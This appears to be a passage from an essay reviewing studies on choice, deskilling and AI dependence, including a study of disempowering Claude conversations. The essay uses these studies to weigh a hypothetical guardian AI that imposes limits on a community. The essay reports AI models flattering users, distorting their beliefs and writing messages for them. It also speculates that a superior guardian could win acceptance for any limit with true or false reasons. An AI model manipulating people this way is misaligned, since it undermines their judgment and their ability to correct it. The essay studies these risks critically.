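Old people in institutions are a better comparison for the residents in one respect, because they have run their own lives before. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that some of the frailty in nursing homes comes from having almost no decisions to make and might be reversible.

In the study, the administrator of a nursing home in Connecticut held a meeting on each of two similar floors. On the fourth floor, she told residents that they were responsible for themselves and should decide how to arrange their furniture and which night to see a film. Each could also choose a plant to look after. On the second floor, she stressed how much the staff would do for residents. The staff would tell them which night their film was on, and the nurses would water their plants.

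Three weeks later, the fourth-floor residents were more alert and active than those on the second floor. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* records that staff ratings of their happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65, while ratings on the second floor fell from 5.99 to 5.84. Everyone still lived in the same institution with the same staff, so a few minor choices, along with a message that they mattered, seem to have improved life even though the limits hadn't changed.

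However, the happiness figures cover only 45 people, about half of those in the study. A more serious problem, which Hall raises in *Hotels and houseplants*, is that the experimenters assigned whole floors, not individuals, to the two treatments. A sunnier corridor or a kinder night nurse could have produced the same difference. Assigning floors was a sensible way to stop neighbours from comparing their treatment, but it means the experiment compared two floors, however many people lived on them.

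The study owes much of its fame to a follow-up eighteen months later. By then, 7 of the 47 residents on the fourth floor had died (15 per cent), compared with 13 of the 44 on the second (30 per cent). In 1977 Rodin and Langer reported a z-score of 3.14 for this gap, meaning that it was 3.14 times the size of a typical chance fluctuation. If the treatment had no effect, a gap that large would occur about once in 600 tries.

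The calculation was wrong. A correction published the next year put the z-score at about 1.7 and called for a more cautious interpretation. Green (2014), a psychologist, puts the chance of such a result at about 8 in 100, above psychologists' usual cutoff of 5 in 100. Green also ran a more common test on the same deaths and again found no significant difference. Hall notes that other papers have cited the follow-up more than 900 times and the correction perhaps three times.

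Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no true effect on mortality, because a result of 8 in 100 is weak evidence of an effect, not evidence that there was none. Even that figure overstates the evidence, since the calculation treats the 91 residents as though each had been randomly assigned individually. The experiment does not justify telling a guardian that houseplants save lives.

Later work has mostly supported the more modest finding about well-being, though the samples were equally small. Knight and Haslam studied a move into a new care home in south-west England, where 27 residents on one floor helped decide how it would look and settled in better than residents who had no say. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* describes an American home that let residents decide when to get up and have breakfast. It also reports that adverse health events became less common after a home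 adopted a more homelike layout and routine. But because the layout and routine changed together, the improvement can't be credited to choice alone.

In an experiment published in 1976, Richard Schulz tested the effect of student visits on 40 nursing-home residents, divided into four groups. One group decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted. A second had visits on the same pattern and knew about them in advance, but had no say. A third had visits without warning, and the fourth had none. The residents who only knew when to expect a visit did as well as those who controlled the visits, and both groups did better than the other two.

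This is encouraging for variant A, whose fixed, published rules also let people know what to expect. Some of what people gain from control may come from predictability. But the reassurance is limited, because a pleasant visit is very different from a ban on the life someone wants, and people may mind having no say much more when they dislike what is coming.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up the residents over the next few years. The two groups who had benefited lost health and zest for life after the visits ended, while the other groups stayed fairly stable. With about ten people in each group, a few illnesses could explain much of this. But if the finding is right, the programme had not made anyone more capable of managing alone. A community that set its own limits for two years and then lost that power might be worse off than one that never had it.

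### Doctors without the machine

People who have used AI can lose a skill even when nobody has taken away any of their options. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of about six patients in every hundred.

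The margin of error puts the fall between 1.6 and 10.5 patients per hundred, so it was probably real, but its cause is less certain. The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use the software, and patients in the later months may have differed from earlier ones. The review found no other study that directly tested whether clinicians lose skill in this way. A single study justifies concern, but it can't show that the effect is general or lasting.

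Doctors who learn with the software from the beginning may fare differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that training with AI improved doctors' later independent work, though they studied only six doctors. Still, a marker on the screen could plausibly teach beginners where to look, even if it also lets experts stop searching for themselves.

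A randomised experiment with schoolchildren gives stronger evidence that the design of the help matters. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand students in a Turkish high school different kinds of help with maths practice. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in practice than those with only their books and notes, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without the chatbot. A second version gave hints prepared with teachers, without giving the answers. Its users did even better in practice, and did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

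So help that leaves the thinking to people seems to weaken their abilities less than help that does it for them. The guardian in variant A decides that certain mountains are too dangerous without giving either kind of help, so the residents never work through the question, with or without hints. It could instead ask people to estimate the risks they still face, then show them its reasoning.

The colonoscopy result also suggests that a guardian's limits could create a reason for keeping them. If the limits made residents worse at judging danger, the guardian could accurately cite their poor judgment in defense of the limits. Anyone assessing that argument would need to know how well the residents judged danger before the guardian arrived.

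### Asking a machine what to do

Spotting a growth on a screen is a narrow skill, but handing over decisions about a marriage or a quarrel comes much closer to giving up self-government. Many people now ask AI models about their marriages and quarrels. Sharma and colleagues studied this by using AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

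One study examines how often a conversation with an AI could disempower the user, and distinguishes three ways this can happen. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, so that she is wrong about the facts. It might subtly pressure her into thinking that jobs matter more to her than trees, so that the value judgment isn't really hers. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but send a public comment written by the AI that doesn't say what she believes.

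Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of these. When they included moderate cases of all three kinds, the rate was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 per cent in software development.

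Many of the users in these cases had asked the AI to tell them whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulative and what to text back, and it did. Some sent the AI's drafts word for word. A few returned to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." Users rarely challenged the AI's moral verdicts.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. They may have enjoyed flattery that was bad for them or, as Sharma and colleagues also suggest, people may have a lasting wish to defer. Either way, approval is a poor test of whether a system leaves people in charge, because a guardian's scores on satisfaction surveys could rise as it took over more and more decisions.

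The study is limited as evidence of decline. It mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what someone values or what she did next. The AI classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient standard because there were only four levels. Most importantly, Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person in a situation, not by what she is capable of. Someone who lets Claude write a break-up message may be able to write her own, and she may have relied on her sister for such messages for years before using Claude.

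Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to show a decline. The study's closest evidence is that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users chose to rate. The kind of person who sends ratings and people's trust in AI may both have changed over that year, so Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

They also don't treat deference as a harm in itself. Children properly defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to put themselves under someone's authority. This agrees with Raz's view that following a better judge can be reasonable. A patient who takes her doctor's advice about a drug still runs her own life. The worry is about the user who asks whether to shower or eat first, and says she can't decide without the AI. The study shows that such users exist, but not whether the AI made them dependent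 or they turned to it because they were already struggling.

### Nobody has tested the guardian

The experiments give some support for explaining unavoidable limits to people, making those limits predictable, and leaving people real decisions within them. The evidence of benefit is strongest for motivation and mood, and much weaker for the ability to run one's own life, which few of these researchers tried to measure.

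Even this advice may not carry over to a far superior system, because explanations protect people's judgment only if people can sometimes find fault with them. The adult in the painting experiment gave a true reason that a six-year-old could more or less check, since other children really would use the room. But the experiment shows only that a reason helps if a child accepts it. A guardian that understands people extremely well could probably find a reason, true or false, that the residents would accept for any limit, and they would stay just as cheerful.

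None of the limits was permanent, either. The painting rules lasted for part of a school day, and the longest study of visits in nursing homes covered a few years. The children could expect to grow up and walk home by themselves. The Polish doctors had trained without the software and still did some procedures without it. A person born under a permanent limit has no earlier skill to fall back on and will never need one. We can't tell from these studies whether that makes her passive or whether she puts her effort into something else.

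The people who set these limits were also not much more capable than the people under them. Parents and nurses make visible mistakes, and children and patients learn a lot by noticing them. The software in the Polish clinics was good at one task and had no authority over anyone. A resident who has never seen the guardian make a mistake might stop checking altogether, or she might find it restful to leave avalanches to the guardian and become more independent about everything else.

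A permanent limit also makes its own effects hard to detect. Budzyń and colleagues could see a decline only because the doctors still did some colonoscopies without the software. If it had been running every time, the doctors' unaided skill could have disappeared without affecting the results. Likewise, when the guardian removes a danger, the residents could lose the ability to judge it and no one would notice. To find out what they can still do, the community would have to let some of them judge real risks on their own from time to time, and have someone other than the guardian assess how well they did.
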